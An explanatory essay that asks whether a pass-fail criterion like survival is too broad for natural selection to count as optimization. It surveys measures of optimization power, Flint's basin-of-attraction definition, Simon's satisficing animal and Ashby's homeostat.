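# Is "survive or not" too broad a target for natural selection to count as optimization?

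## The objection and the definitions of optimization it tests

Natural selection is the process by which inherited traits become more or less common in a population because the organisms that carry them leave more or fewer descendants. Biologists and computer scientists often call it an optimization process, meaning roughly that it runs through a great many possible organisms and keeps the better ones. *Evolution*, an introductory page on LessWrong, a discussion site about reasoning and AI, states that evolution has "a single clear criterion", relative reproductive fitness.

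Many different organisms meet the criterion of surviving and reproducing. Nematodes, roundworms that may have only a few hundred neurons, meet it, and so do humans, who have tens of billions. Bacteria, oaks and whales meet it too, and all of these lineages have been evolving for the same length of time. Critics of the view that natural selection optimizes think this variety refutes that view. They argue that a test so many different things can pass does not specify a particular target, so passing it is not optimization, or at least not in a useful sense.

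Natural selection needs a population in which individuals vary, offspring inherit some of that variation, and some variants survive and reproduce more than others. The variants that leave more descendants become more common without anyone choosing them. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about AI and reasoning, describes this in *An Alien God* as plain cause and effect, in which a gene spreads if its effects make copies of that gene more frequent in the next generation. Biologists call the expected number of descendants of a type in a given environment its fitness. Small differences in fitness compound. Suppose one cell in a thousand belongs to a type that leaves 10% more descendants per generation than the rest. After a hundred generations, that type has multiplied about 14,000 times as much as its rivals (1.1 to the hundredth power) and makes up some 93% of the population, even though the rivals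 were also able to survive. In a small population, chance can outweigh such an advantage, an effect called genetic drift.

Fitness includes both survival and reproduction, so "survive or not" leaves out reproduction. Much of the dispute depends on that omission.

### What the critics argue

The neuroscientist Romain Brette (2017) worked out the objection most fully, in a blog post on whether optimization is a good metaphor for evolution. Brette was addressing neuroscientists' habit of explaining the brain by naming what it is optimal for. Brette argued that optimization needs a criterion that exists before the process starts, and that evolution usually has none. Language, which people like to claim the brain evolved for, did not exist before there were speakers. The colour vision of bees and the colours of the flowers they visit suit each other, so each kept changing what counted as good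 for the other.

Survival seems to qualify as a target, since every lineage has faced it from the start. Brette granted that this might be correct but argued that it makes the optimization metaphor nearly useless, because survival "applies equally to all living species". On this account, nematodes and humans are equally well adapted, yet their nervous systems are very different and many species have no brain, so the shared criterion doesn't explain why humans speak and nematodes don't.

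Two years earlier Brette had made a similar point with an analogy. Even if people tend to pursue their own interest, wanting to be rich doesn't explain why the rich are rich, because the poor wanted it too. The poor may be richer than they would have been without that desire, but where they ended up depended on where they started and what happened on the way. For the same reason, Brette wrote, "there are many species, not a single 'optimal' one".

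This argument is sound as far as it goes, because a cause common to two cases can't by itself explain the difference between them. But it is about explanation and leaves open whether the common cause is an optimization process. In the 2015 post, Brette allowed that it might be one locally, since fitness tends to rise along a lineage until the process can raise it no further. He also accepts optimality reasoning for limited problems, such as how much energy a nerve fibre uses to send a signal. He thinks, however, that the optimization metaphor fails at the scale of the whole organism. (The case of bacteria in a flask addresses whether selection can still help explain brains.) He keeps to this general view in *The brain, in theory* (2026), where he contrasts the brain as a developing community of living cells with "an optimized assembly of machine components".

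Neil Warren's dialogue *Evolution is an observation, not a process* (2024), posted on LessWrong, gives a blunter version of the objection. One speaker, B, calls evolution an "optimization miracle", and the other, A, asks B to name the most successful life form on Earth. B suggests humans, of whom there are 8 billion, and A points to more than 30 billion chickens. B tries ants, at 20 quadrillion, and A objects that they belong to thousands of species with quite different genomes. The next possible measure is total genetic material, which might favor a pig over an ant because a pig has far more cells, but A brings up a water flea with 25% more genes than a human. B then falls back on power over the environment. A replies with mitochondria, the parts of a cell that produce most of its energy. Their ancestors were free-living microbes that larger cells captured, so they hardly count as powerful,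 yet they are found all over the living world. A concludes that there is no optimization pressure at all, only a selection effect, in which the genomes we see are the ones that didn't vanish.

The search for an overall winner fails, but it was probably the wrong search, because natural selection works on differences between variants in the same population, where one can crowd out another. The theory doesn't rank chickens against water fleas, so the lack of an overall winner doesn't settle whether one chicken gene does better than another.

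One reader replied to Warren that evolution has no single timeless objective but does seem to optimize a slowly changing one. Warren initially disagreed, arguing that anyone who calls a process optimization should state exactly what it optimizes, and that otherwise the word is probably just a "curiosity stopper". Another reader suggested speaking only of natural selection, because "evolution" could include asteroid strikes, and argued that natural selection selects for something just as a dog breeder does. In the same thread, Warren wrote, "I think I'm wrong about this."

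Warren's demand for a stated criterion is fair, and it still stands after the retreat. *Defining optimization* explains that without one, someone can claim afterwards that whatever a system did was exactly what it was optimizing for, so even a rock would count as very good at being that rock.

The mildest version of the objection is a comment on Alex Flint's essay *The ground of optimization* (2020). The essay defines an optimizing system as one that tends to move from anywhere in a broad basin of attraction into a much smaller set of target states, even if something disturbs it along the way. The basin is the set of starting states that lead to the target. The target set may hold one state or very many, as long as it is small compared with the basin.

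A reader's comment under the essay applies this definition to a whole planet. The possible states are all arrangements of matter on it, the basin is every arrangement that counts as living, and the target set is every arrangement in which the kinds and numbers of living things stay roughly steady. If a predator becomes so good at hunting that it eats all its prey, it dies out too, and the remaining species settle into a new balance. The commenter therefore thinks that natural selection meets the definition. But many different balances are possible, and life on Earth happened to settle into one that includes intelligence, so the commenter calls it "not quite right" to claim that selection optimized for intelligence. The definition also has no notion of "best", or even of "better".

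The comment is about how whole ecosystems last, which differs from competition between variants in one population, but the worry about the many valleys applies to both.

### Three separate complaints

These critics tend to run together three claims, any of which could be true while the others are false.

One claim in the objection is that too many states count as success for reaching one of them to be an achievement. Checking this requires estimating how many arrangements pass and how many fail, and the failures are easy to forget because they aren't around to look at. Yudkowsky's *Optimization* (2008) opens with the biologist Richard Dawkins's remark that, however many ways there may be of being alive, there are "vastly more ways of being dead".

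The objection can also concern ranking. "Survive or not" is a pass-fail criterion, which sorts outcomes into acceptable and unacceptable without ordering the acceptable ones. Critics who raise this point argue that optimization requires some acceptable outcomes to be better than others. Whether a criterion ranks outcomes is separate from how many it accepts. A lock that opens to any of three codes out of a million has a tiny target set but doesn't rank the three codes, and a marathon ranks its runners even if all of them finish.

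Brette mostly does not support the ranking complaint, though he is easily mistaken for a supporter. Biologists sometimes argue that organisms need only be "good enough", and their stock example is the squid's giant axon, a thick nerve fibre that triggers the animal's escape reflex. In the classic model of the axon's electrical pulses, each pulse uses three to four times as much energy as it strictly has to. These biologists argue that the waste makes no difference because the fibre rarely fires. Brette finds this argument weak because even a small waste of energy creates some selection pressure when resources are scarce, and because selection acts on genes that affect all of an animal's axons, not on this one fibre by itself.

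The remaining complaint is that there is no fixed criterion. The bees and flowers are one example, and Brette's *Outline of an existentialist theory of evolution* gives a more formal one. In it, a hypothetical bacterium B poisons an organism A and so displaces it. A mutant of B, called C, reproduces faster than B and displaces it in turn, but the substances C makes are harmless to A, so C and A can coexist. "Displaces" is therefore not an ordering in the mathematical sense, which would require C to displace A as well. Brette infers that evolution does not maximize any general, external criterion. He makes an exception for efficient use of resources, which he expects to reach an optimum in the sense that evolution can't improve it any further.

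Stephen Fowler's *There are meaningful distinctions between evolution and other processes* made the same objection without relying on the number of survivors. It argued that what selection favours depends on which organisms are already there, so the target changes as the population does. A commenter replied with the example of AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself. The best way to play changed as its opponent did, but the objective was always checkmate. Likewise, one could hold that the objective in evolution is always fitness, while the traits that bring it keep changing. Fowler reported losing "substantial confidence" in the original argument. The reply seems right about the objective, but a player who beats the latest version of itself won't necessarily beat earlier versions, and a gene that outcompetes its current rivals might not outcompete earlier ones.

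Eight cases, from a bottle cap to the genes of a fruit-fly embryo, will test these complaints one by one.

### Counting optimization in bits

"Too large" is a claim about quantity, so it needs a measure. Yudkowsky proposed one in *Optimization* and set it out more fully in *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008). Take the state space, which is the set of all arrangements the system could be in. Rank the states from worse to better. Count the states at least as good as the one the system reached, call it x, and divide by the number of states in the whole space. The measure is the negative logarithm, to base 2, of that share:

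OP(x) = −log₂ (number of states at least as good as x / number of states in the space)

*Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023), a later restatement, gives the example of a system that reaches the second best of eight possible outcomes. Two of the eight are at least that good, a share of one quarter, so the score is 2 bits. The best outcome would score 3 bits and the worst 0. Each extra bit halves the share, so a score of 20 bits corresponds to a target of about one in a million possible outcomes.

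Plain counting treats all states as equally likely. The more general version replaces the count with a baseline, the probability distribution over states expected without the process being judged. The score is then minus log₂ of the baseline probability of getting a state at least as good as x.

Now put a pass-fail criterion into the formula. There are only two ranks. If x passes, the states at least as good as x are exactly the states that pass, which is to say the target set. So for every x that passes,

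OP(x) = −log₂ (|target| / |space|)

where the bars stand for the number of states in a set. If x fails, every state is at least as good as x, the share is 1, and the score is 0. All passers get the same number. Score a nematode and a human as two states in one space, under the bare test of being alive, and they come out equal. To that extent the measure bears Brette out.

The common score can still be very high. There are 4¹⁰⁰ possible DNA sequences 100 letters long, which is 2²⁰⁰, or about 1.6 × 10⁶⁰. Suppose that 2¹⁰⁰ of them, about 1.3 × 10³⁰, do some job that keeps a cell alive. Each of these winners scores 100 bits. Doubling the number of winners lowers the score by only one bit, and the score reaches zero only when every sequence passes. An objection that the target is too broad therefore has to be about its share of the space, which the number or variety of winners doesn't determine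 on its own.

Yudkowsky's own example is a Toyota Corolla. It is optimized, even though it is not optimal, because almost any other arrangement of its roughly 10²⁹ atoms would not be a car. Faster, safer and more efficient cars are possible. He says the same of the Hillman Minx, a quite different car. Both hit the target "working car", and each is still just as improbable.

When the criterion does rank the passers, the score splits into two parts. Anything at least as good as a passer must itself pass, so the baseline probability is the chance of passing multiplied by the chance that a passer does this well. Logarithms turn the product into a sum:

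OP(x) = −log₂ P(pass) − log₂ P(at least as good as x, given a pass)

Suppose one arrangement in a thousand can survive, and one in a thousand of those leaves at least as many descendants as x does. Then x scores about 20 bits, about 10 for surviving and 10 for its rank among the survivors. Critics who think the target set is too large are claiming that the bits for surviving are negligible, while those who think survival doesn't rank the survivors are claiming that the bits for rank are zero. An experiment can find many bits for surviving and none for rank, or the reverse.

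The measure depends on the baseline, and the choice of baseline is open to a lot of argument. If the baseline is a random arrangement of an animal's atoms, the chance of getting anything alive is tiny, so the score is enormous. If the baseline is the offspring of a living parent with one random mutation, and half of such offspring survive, then survival scores only one bit, even though the target set is the same. Random atoms are the right baseline for asking how special living things are among lumps of matter, and mutant offspring are the right one for asking what selection did in one generation. One commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* thought that finding the correct default distribution was "the entire problem, basically", since a taco is easy to get in Berkeley but hard to get in a desert.

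The formula also measures only the outcome. A reader of *Optimization* objected that exhaustive search is usually the best method if nobody counts the trials or the time. A lucky accident and a billion years of selection get the same number of bits if they end in the same state. Flint's definition is stricter, because a lucky accident has no tendency to happen again after a disturbance.

The formula requires an ordering. If gene variant A displaces B, B displaces C, and C displaces A, there is no consistent way to count the variants "at least as good as" A, so there is no score to compute. Yudkowsky noted in *Optimization* (2008) that such cycles are quite possible in evolutionary biology, and that a system does not count as optimizing while it goes around one.

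## A bottle cap, a billiard table and a gas: how small must a target set be?

Flint's definition of an optimizing system doesn't use scores or orderings. Applying it involves choosing a state space and a target set within it, then finding the basin of attraction. The system is optimizing if the basin is larger than the target set and the system still moves toward the target after perturbations, meaning limited outside interference. In one place Flint requires only that the target set be smaller than the basin, but elsewhere Flint requires it to be "small".

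The system includes everything involved, so for a house under construction it includes the builders as well as the bricks. Nobody has to decide which part does the optimizing, which suits natural selection because it has no builder.

### Running the definition on five systems

A ball in a valley counts as an optimizing system. The states are the ball's positions and velocities, the basin is every place in the valley, and the target set is the bottom, or several bottoms if the valley has several dips. Flint calls this a weak case because the ball still reaches a bottom if it is pushed on its way down, but not if it is reshaped into a cube. Adding a robot that moves the ball down would make the system stronger, because the robot could also lift the ball over a wall.

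Daniel Filan used a bottle cap, an example he credits to Abram Demski, to test definitions of optimization, and he looks back on the argument in *Frankfurt-style counterexamples for definitions of optimization*. His opponents held that a thing optimizes for a goal if the goal is better achieved with the thing in place than without it, or than with a random scramble of it. A cap passes their test because it keeps water in a bottle much more reliably than no cap would, though it is only a rigid object of the right shape. It fails Flint's definition because the target set is no smaller than the basin: both consist of all the arrangements with the water inside the bottle. A molecule placed outside has no tendency to come back.

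Balls rolling around a billiard table eventually stop. Flint denies that the table is an optimizing system, because if someone moves one ball while the others are rolling, the balls come to rest in a different arrangement. A satellite fails to qualify for a similar reason, since a nudge puts it into a new orbit and it has no tendency to return to the old one.

Whether the billiard table counts as optimizing depends on the target, though. It doesn't if the target is one particular arrangement of the balls, but it easily does if the target is every state in which all the balls are still. At least one ball is moving in almost all possible states, and a shove only delays the balls coming to rest. The ball in the valley relies on friction in the same way.

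Flint's last case is the universe running down toward maximum entropy, the spread-out, disordered condition that isolated matter eventually reaches. A gas in a box does the same on a small scale, and its arrangements are easier to count. If the box holds 100 molecules, each in the left or right half, then the left half has between 40 and 60 of them in about 96% of the 2¹⁰⁰ possible arrangements. With 10,000 molecules, more than 99.99% of arrangements put between 48% and 52% on the left. A real box holds vastly more molecules, so "evenly spread" covers practically every arrangement. A gas that starts in one corner reliably moves into this set and returns to it after a disturbance. By Flint's reasoning, the gas is still not an optimizing system, or is an extremely weak one at most, because the target set is almost as large as the basin.

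The gas is the only one of the five that fails to count as optimization just because its target set is too large. Critics who think survival is too broad a target are in effect claiming that it resembles the evenly spread gas.

Flint's example of a tree is closer to the question about survival, because it counts as optimization even though a huge number of outcomes are acceptable. The tree stands in a sealed block of soil and air, 100 metres on each side, and the target set is every arrangement of the atoms in which the tree has grown to its full size. That set is enormous because branches can fork in so many ways, but it is a small part of all the possible arrangements, the great majority of which are a uniform haze. If someone cuts off a branch, the tree still ends up in the target set, but in a different arrangement. If they cut it at the base, it may sprout a new trunk.

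If the target is "a living tree" instead of "a full-grown tree", the basin and the target set are the same, since both contain every state with a viable tree in it. A dead tree doesn't come back to life, just as an escaped water molecule doesn't come back into the bottle. So the survival of one organism fails Flint's definition for the same reason as the bottle cap. Living arrangements are extremely rare, but the organism starts out in one. A population differs because it can start with variants that will die out.

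A system may also not stay in its target set forever. Even the sealed tree eventually uses up its energy and decays, so Flint suggests either assuming an outside power supply or judging a system only up to a stated time. *Defining optimization* raises a similar problem with ergodic systems, which spread through their whole state space given enough time. Such a system can't stay in a target set permanently, so any optimization in it must be temporary.

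### The one-way bottle cap

The critic who applied Flint's definition to a whole planet works at the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory. In notes that a colleague posted under the essay, she objected that Flint gives no rule for how large the basin and the target set should be, and she used the bottle cap to show why this matters.

Suppose the bottle stands in a sealed room, and its cap lets water molecules in but not out. The loose molecules in the room bounce around until each one hits the cap and goes through. A real cap like this would need a power supply, because the second law of thermodynamics forbids sorting molecules without using energy. With Flint's sets, which both have all the water inside the bottle, this is not an optimizing system. It becomes one if the basin also includes states with water in the room, although the cap and the water behave as before. With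 an ordinary cap, it is not an optimizing system for either basin.

She concluded that a proper description should start with a basin larger than the target set, and that the system's behaviour should then determine whether it counts as an optimizer, whatever the relative sizes of the two. She was willing to count the universe as well. She considers a system that gets nearly everything in its basin into the target set a strong optimizer, while Flint considers it an extremely weak one.

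Part of her problem goes away if the basin isn't a matter of choice. In the mathematics of dynamical systems, which Flint's definition follows closely, the basin is the set of all starting states that lead to the target set. For the one-way cap, those include states with water in the room, so Flint's sets would be wrong for that cap, and putting one molecule outside the bottle would show the mistake. Behaviour fixes the basin, as she wanted, but only after someone has chosen the state space, the target set and the boundary between the system and whatever disturbs it.

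That boundary matters a lot in her version of the satellite example. Thin air and the pressure of sunlight gradually slow a satellite down. If the target is "scorched junk on the ground", the satellite therefore behaves like a ball in a valley, and any thrusters that correct its orbit are a disturbance. But if the target is "this particular orbit", the thrusters are part of the system and the drag is the disturbance.

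However, her proposal to ignore relative size seems wrong. She measures how reliably a system reaches its target, but Flint is also concerned with how hard the target would be to miss. If reliability were enough, anyone could make a system a nearly perfect optimizer by counting almost every state as a success.

### Counting states is the wrong way to measure size

Another reader of Flint's essay asked whether a system is still optimizing if its target set is just one state short of the whole space. It is if the target set only has to be smaller than the whole space, but presumably not if the set has to be small. Flint gives no cut-off for "small", and it is hard to see what could justify one.

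Another reader found that you can make any system look powerful by adding variables to its description that only reset to zero at every step. If a system moves from 8 possible states into 4, adding 20 such variables, each starting at 0 or 1, expands the basin to about 8.4 million states, while the target set still has 4. The extra optimization is real only if the variables are part of the system itself, like memory cells that a computer wipes, and not just part of the description.

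Infinite spaces cause a different problem. *Motivations for the Definition of an Optimisation Space* describes a program that calculates square roots by starting with a positive guess and improving it. For the square root of 2, it ends up close to 1.414. But there are as many real numbers between 1.41 and 1.42 as there are positive real numbers, in the sense that the two sets can be paired off with none left over. Counted this way, the target set is no smaller than the basin, even though the program has obviously accomplished something.

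The essay's remedy is to compare probabilities. If a guess is equally likely to be any number between 0 and 10, it has a one in a thousand chance of falling between 1.41 and 1.42. Someone has to choose the range, because no distribution makes all the positive numbers equally likely. According to the essay, finite spaces need probabilities too, because a target set can contain fewer states than the basin and still be where the system would probably have gone anyway, so that reaching it is no achievement.

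The reverse also holds. A juggler only has to keep a ball off the floor, and the ball can be in thousands of places in the air. The target set therefore includes nearly every place the ball could be, but without the juggler the ball would end up on the floor. A target that excludes only one state can be trivial or demanding, depending on how likely that state was.

Using probabilities also deals with the dummy variables, provided that the baseline treats them as certain to be zero, because they then have no effect on the target's share. A commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* made the same point with a list of outcomes that contains one ordinary world and "a zillion ways to break the laws of physics". If outcomes are only counted, anyone who leaves the laws of physics intact gets credit for hitting one item on a vast list. The commenter proposed measuring against what would have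 happened otherwise, which removes the credit because the other items were never going to happen.

Whether an option is the best also depends on which space of options is considered. *Reachable Global Optimization in AI Systems* (2026) distinguishes the best solution in a whole formal space from the best one a particular AI system can reach, and calls it "false globality" to present the second as the first. An evolving lineage also reaches only some of the theoretically possible forms, so calling an organism optimal means little without saying which alternatives it beat.

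Probabilities don't help with a system that only preserves the status quo. One reader imagined a highly capable AI with the sole goal of keeping a chess set in a certain position, which abandons that goal once anyone disturbs the pieces. Its basin and target set are identical, so Flint's definition groups it with the bottle cap. That looks like a mistake, since the AI could defeat many kinds of attempts to move the pieces.

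A finer description of the states may solve this problem. If the state space includes intruders, the guard moves the system from "pieces in place, hand reaching for them" to "pieces in place, no hand near them", and the target set is smaller than the basin. The same change helps with survival. A hungry animal that finds food moves from "alive and starving" to "alive and fed", which narrows the set of possible states even though the animal was alive throughout.

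### Naming the target afterwards

A target set can also be too small. Once a system has come to rest, anyone can declare its exact final state to have been the target, and a billiard table would then count as a powerful optimizer wherever its balls stopped. Alex Altair, who works on the theory of agents, discusses this paradox in *Draft: Detecting optimization* (2023). In a continuous space, a single exact state has probability zero, so the system gets an absurd, infinite score.

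Yudkowsky replies in *Measuring Optimization Power* that naming a target is worthwhile only if it shortens the description of what a system will do. Stating what the system is aiming for, and how good it is at getting it, adds length to the description, so it has to let us leave out even more.

In Yudkowsky's example, someone flips a coin 30 times and gets a random-looking sequence. Supposing that a mind wanted exactly that sequence doesn't shorten the description, because specifying the target takes 30 bits, as many as listing the flips. If the coin lands heads all 30 times, "all heads" is a much shorter description than the list.

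Altair makes the argument with probabilities. Suppose one coin in 10,000 always lands heads. A fair coin gives 20 heads in a row about once in a million tries, so after 20 heads the trick coin is about 100 times as likely as the fair one. One can also imagine a trick coin that always produces a particular jumbled sequence. But there are about a million possible sequences, and if there could be a trick coin for each, the one-in-10,000 chance has to be divided among them all. That division cancels the million-fold advantage of a perfect fit, so after a jumbled sequence the odds of a trick coin are still about one in 10,000.

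Yudkowsky doesn't think saving space is quite enough. If a coin always lands heads, we don't need to say that it wants to, because "it always lands heads" predicts just as well. A target becomes useful when, after disturbing a system, people can no longer predict its intermediate steps in detail but can still predict a narrow final outcome. This is close to Flint's condition about perturbations. Yudkowsky acknowledges that it also depends on the observer, since a mind able to calculate every step might never need to mention targets.

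To make the test depend less on what strikes people as special, Altair proposes using Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given result. The binary digits of pi look random, but a short program generates them, so a coin whose flips produced them would deserve suspicion. Dingle and Hutter (2026) give this approach some support in *Simplicity and Complexity in Combinatorial Optimization*, where they argue that the extremes of an optimization problem are, under certain circumstances, more likely to be simple in this sense. A simple outcome is therefore a reasonable clue to optimization, but many simple outcomes have ordinary causes. A commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* points out that an ice cube has lower Kolmogorov complexity than the same amount of liquid water, and suggests that falling complexity might be what optimization is. By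 that standard, water freezing in an ice tray would count as optimization.

"It will survive" can pass Yudkowsky's test only if it is a prediction about something specified in advance. If it only means that whatever is still around later will have survived, it fits every outcome and shortens no message. A prediction that a rock will still be there next year will probably be right, but you already knew that from the ordinary stability of rocks, much as with the coin that always lands heads. The prediction is more useful for a tree that has just lost half its branches in a storm. Nobody can predict where the new shoots will fork, but "there will be a living tree here" rules out nearly everything those atoms could do.

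For selection, the prediction must specify which variants will survive. Suppose that one bacterium in a thousand carries a mutation that protects it from an antibiotic, and that a biologist predicts, before adding the drug, that all the survivors will carry it. Each survivor that carries the mutation takes about 10 fewer bits to describe using this prediction than using the original frequencies. Fifty such survivors save about 500 bits, which should easily exceed the number needed to state the prediction.

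The test also quantifies Brette's complaint that survival doesn't explain the differences between species. In the earlier example, where 2¹⁰⁰ of the 2²⁰⁰ DNA sequences work, specifying one sequence takes 200 bits. If the recipient knows that the sequence works, and can tell working sequences from broken ones, specifying it takes only 100 more bits. Survival doesn't explain those 100 bits, which identify one sequence among all those that work.

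### A degree, a baseline or an ordering

No repair is generally accepted. *Defining optimization*, part of a wiki by the research group Dovetail, says that there is no accepted formal definition and that people tend to feel they "know it when they see it". Altair acknowledges in *About this wiki* that the wiki's claims on the subject are the group's opinion.

The easiest fix is to treat a target's smallness as a matter of degree, as Flint already does with robustness, so that nobody has to say where "small" begins. If all states are equally likely, a target of 999 states out of 1,000 scores about 0.0014 bits, and the evenly spread gas of 100 molecules scores about 0.05 bits. These scores are only as accurate as the probabilities used to calculate them.

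In *Draft: Introduction to optimization* (2023), Altair imagines dropping probes onto a fog-covered planet, where they roll to the bottoms of craters that nobody knew about. This would be very surprising to someone who expected each probe to stay near its landing place, but not at all surprising to someone with a map of the craters. Altair accepts that the measurement is "relative to what you care about measuring against". Using the same baseline for every comparison makes the scores comparable, but it doesn't make that baseline right.

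A commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* worried that, on this approach, someone who knew everything would never see optimization, because nothing would surprise them. The reply gave the example of a robot that tidies a room. If the room had a 1 in 2,048 chance of being tidy without the robot, a tidy room counts as 11 bits of optimization, however well the observer understands the robot.

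Filan's later essay raises a problem for this reply. It borrows from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, whose thought experiments involve a person who does something willingly, although someone else stood ready to make them do it anyway. Filan realized that in similar cases, an optimizer's goals would be achieved just as well without it. Suppose a second robot waits in the cupboard, ready to tidy the room if the first one doesn't. The first robot does the same work as before, but its score drops to roughly zero because the room would be tidied without it. Comparing outcomes with and without the thing can credit a bottle cap with optimization but not a robot.

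Dovetail's page *Optimization* defines an optimizing system as one whose path through the state space goes up a given ordering of states. This definition needs no target set, which helps with goals that have no end point, such as getting richer or travelling as fast as possible. *Order-theoretic optimization* adds that an ordering shows whether a system is improving but usually can't show which of two systems is improving more strongly. That comparison requires something extra, such as a probability measure, so the problem of the baseline returns. *Some Problems with Ordinal Optimization Frame* (2024) is more sceptical of orderings, which it considers quite limiting without some measure of how much better one state is than another.

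If optimization means moving up an ordering, a ball rolling downhill also qualifies, as does almost anything else that settles down. Dovetail accepts this and regards agents as the more interesting kind of optimizer. *Robust Constraint*, an unfinished essay, rejects any notion of optimization that includes the rolling ball, unless someone can show that the notion is useful, and proposes talking about constraints instead. A set of constraints is robust for a given time if, at the end of that time, every state the system could be in is still at least as good as some chosen standard. This would cover the AI guarding the chess set, which doesn't move up an ordering because it stays where it is, but it would also cover the bottle cap. Constraints are meant to avoid part of the problem of targets named afterwards, on the grounds that they don't imply a purpose, but using them also means giving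 up on distinguishing the cap from the guard.

Altair's orderings allow ties. If the aim is to get as many heads as possible from three coin flips, the eight sequences fall into four ranks. Three heads score 3 bits, two score 1 bit, one scores about 0.2 and none scores 0. A pass-fail criterion has only two ranks, so a system can move up only once, from failure to success.

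## A foraging animal that only has to eat in time: optimizing against a pass mark

A hungry animal starves unless it finds its next meal before its reserves run out, and a meal at the last moment counts as much as an early one. Herbert Simon, an American social scientist, modelled such an animal in his 1956 paper "Rational choice and the structure of the environment". Economists usually assumed that a rational agent ranks everything it could do and picks the best option. Simon wanted to know how much of this ranking and choosing an animal needs to do to stay alive.

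### Simon's maze

The animal lives in a network of branching paths. A few of the junctions, chosen at random, hold a heap of food, and each heap is enough for one meal. The animal wanders at random until it sees food, then walks over and eats it. If it has energy to spare after that, it rests. Nigel Franks (1994), in *Collective Intelligence and Limited Rationality in the Organization of Ant Colonies*, sets out the model using four quantities:

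- p, the proportion of junctions that hold food
- d, the average number of paths leading on from a junction
- v, the number of moves ahead that the animal can see
- H, the largest number of moves it can make between meals without starving

The animal sees d junctions one move away, d² junctions two moves away, and so on up to dᵛ at the edge of its vision. Each move therefore brings dᵛ new junctions into view, and the chance that none of them holds food is (1 − p) multiplied by itself dᵛ times. The animal can make H moves, but it needs the last v of them to walk to whatever it spots, so it gets H − v chances to spot something. It starves only if all of them fail:

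P(starve) = (1 − p)^((H − v) × dᵛ)

The chance of survival, from one meal to the next, is 1 minus this.

In Simon's example, one junction in 10,000 holds food, ten paths leave each junction, the animal sees three moves ahead, and H − v is 100. Each move reveals 1,000 new junctions and so has a 9.5% chance of revealing food. The chance of seeing none in 100 moves is about one in 22,000 (Franks gives a rougher figure of one in 10,000). If H − v rises by a third, to 133, this risk drops to about one in 600,000. If the animal instead sees four moves ahead, each move reveals ten times as many junctions, and the risk drops to roughly one in 10⁴³. An animal that saw only the junction it was standing on would have about a 1% chance of finding food in 100 moves.

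This animal never compares two routes or two meals. Simon wrote that it has "neither the senses nor the wits" to find an optimal path, and the calculations show that it can survive without one. It only needs to recognize food and notice when it is hungry. If it also needs water or warmth, it only has to get the minimum it needs of each, without the exchange rate between a drink and a meal that an economist's rational agent would need.

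How well this works depends on the maze as much as on the animal. If only one junction in a million held food, the same animal would starve about nine times out of ten.

### Satisficing

Simon called this way of choosing satisficing. Callebaut (2007), in *Herbert Simon’s Silent Revolution*, defines it as choosing an option that meets or exceeds an "aspiration level", which need not be the best or the only one that would do. The search ends at the first option that meets the level.

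In many of Simon's applications, the level can change. Someone selling a house might start by refusing anything under a certain price, lower the price after a month without offers, and raise it if three buyers turn up on the first day. If no offers come, the seller can also look for buyers elsewhere. *Modeling Managerial Search Behavior based on Simon's Concept of Satisficing* (2021) quotes Simon's suggestion that the more persistent an organism is, the more it widens its search instead of lowering its standards. The animal in the maze has less freedom than the seller because its body sets the level, and failing to find food doesn't reduce how much it needs.

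Simon's argument for satisficing was about what a chooser can know and compute, not about laziness or settling for second best. In his Nobel lecture, which Callebaut quotes, he said that people can either find the best solution in a simplified world or find a satisfactory one in a more realistic world. A chess player can't work out the best move, because the game has far too many continuations, but can often find a good one.

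### The homeostat

The philosopher Marcin Miłkowski notes in *Models of Environment* (2016) that Simon acknowledged his animal's likeness to the robots of his contemporary Grey Walter, a British neurophysiologist. The psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby built an even closer match to a bare pass mark, the homeostat, in England in 1948 and described it in his book *Design for a Brain*.

The homeostat had four connected units, each with a magnetic needle that could swing to either side. Each needle's position affected the currents in all four units, and so influenced the other needles. Ashby treated the needle positions as "essential variables", his term for quantities such as body temperature that have to stay within limits if an animal is to live. Whenever a needle swung too far, a switch in its unit stepped to another of 25 settings, which changed how the unit responded to the others. Ashby took the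 values for these settings from a table of random numbers. The four switches allowed 390,625 combinations, and the switching continued until the machine reached one that kept all the needles within their limits.

Ashby could then reverse a connection or tie two needles together. If the old settings no longer kept the needles within bounds, the switches stepped again until they reached settings that did. Walter compared the machine to a cat by the fire, which stirs only when something disturbs it and then goes back to sleep.

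The homeostat doesn't measure how good a setting is. Its switches stop whether a setting holds the needles dead centre or lets them swing almost to the limit. The machine still fits Flint's definition well, provided enough of the combinations are stable. It starts from a wide range of settings, ends in the smaller set of stable ones, and returns to that set after a disturbance. So a system can move reliably from failure to success with a criterion that only separates pass from fail.

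### Calling it maximization

Satisficing becomes a form of maximizing if we give every acceptable outcome a value of 1 and every other outcome a value of 0. A satisficer that reaches any acceptable outcome has then achieved the highest possible value.

This scoring matters when the outcome is uncertain, because options can then differ in their chance of scoring 1. Suppose a small bird needs 10 units of food to survive the night. One bush always yields 9 units, and another yields either 4 or 14 with equal probability. Both average 9, so a bird that maximized its average intake would have no preference, but only the second bush gives it any chance of surviving. If the bird needed only 8 units, it should choose the first bush, which is certain to be enough. Thomas Caraco and colleagues reported in 1980 that yellow-eyed juncos, small North American birds, switched towards the riskier option when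 short of food. Later experiments with other species have given mixed results. *Quantifying Bounded Rationality* (2025) applies similar reasoning to managers, who can compare sets of projects by their probability of meeting several aspiration levels at once.

Even when the outcome is only pass or fail, ways of passing can therefore be ranked by how likely they are to succeed. Simon's formula also gives such a ranking. His original animal and one that can search for a third longer both nearly always find their next meal in time, but the original has about a 64% chance of surviving 10,000 meals in a row, while the other has about a 98% chance.

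But the 0-or-1 function doesn't quite describe what Simon's animal does. The animal rests once it has eaten enough. An animal that maximized its chance of survival would keep searching even if that only raised the chance from 99.995% to 99.996%. The two animals would behave alike only if survival were certain.

Critics complain, more basically, that the redescription always works. Callebaut quotes the economist Sidney Winter, who wrote in 1964 that "any behavior can in one way or another be rationalized as maximizing behavior". If someone buys the first decent coat they see, a defender of maximization can say that they maximized their satisfaction minus the time and effort of looking at more coats. Winter replied that this only moves the problem back a step. The shopper would first have to learn how good the unseen coats were likely to be and work out how long to search, which may be harder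 than buying a coat.

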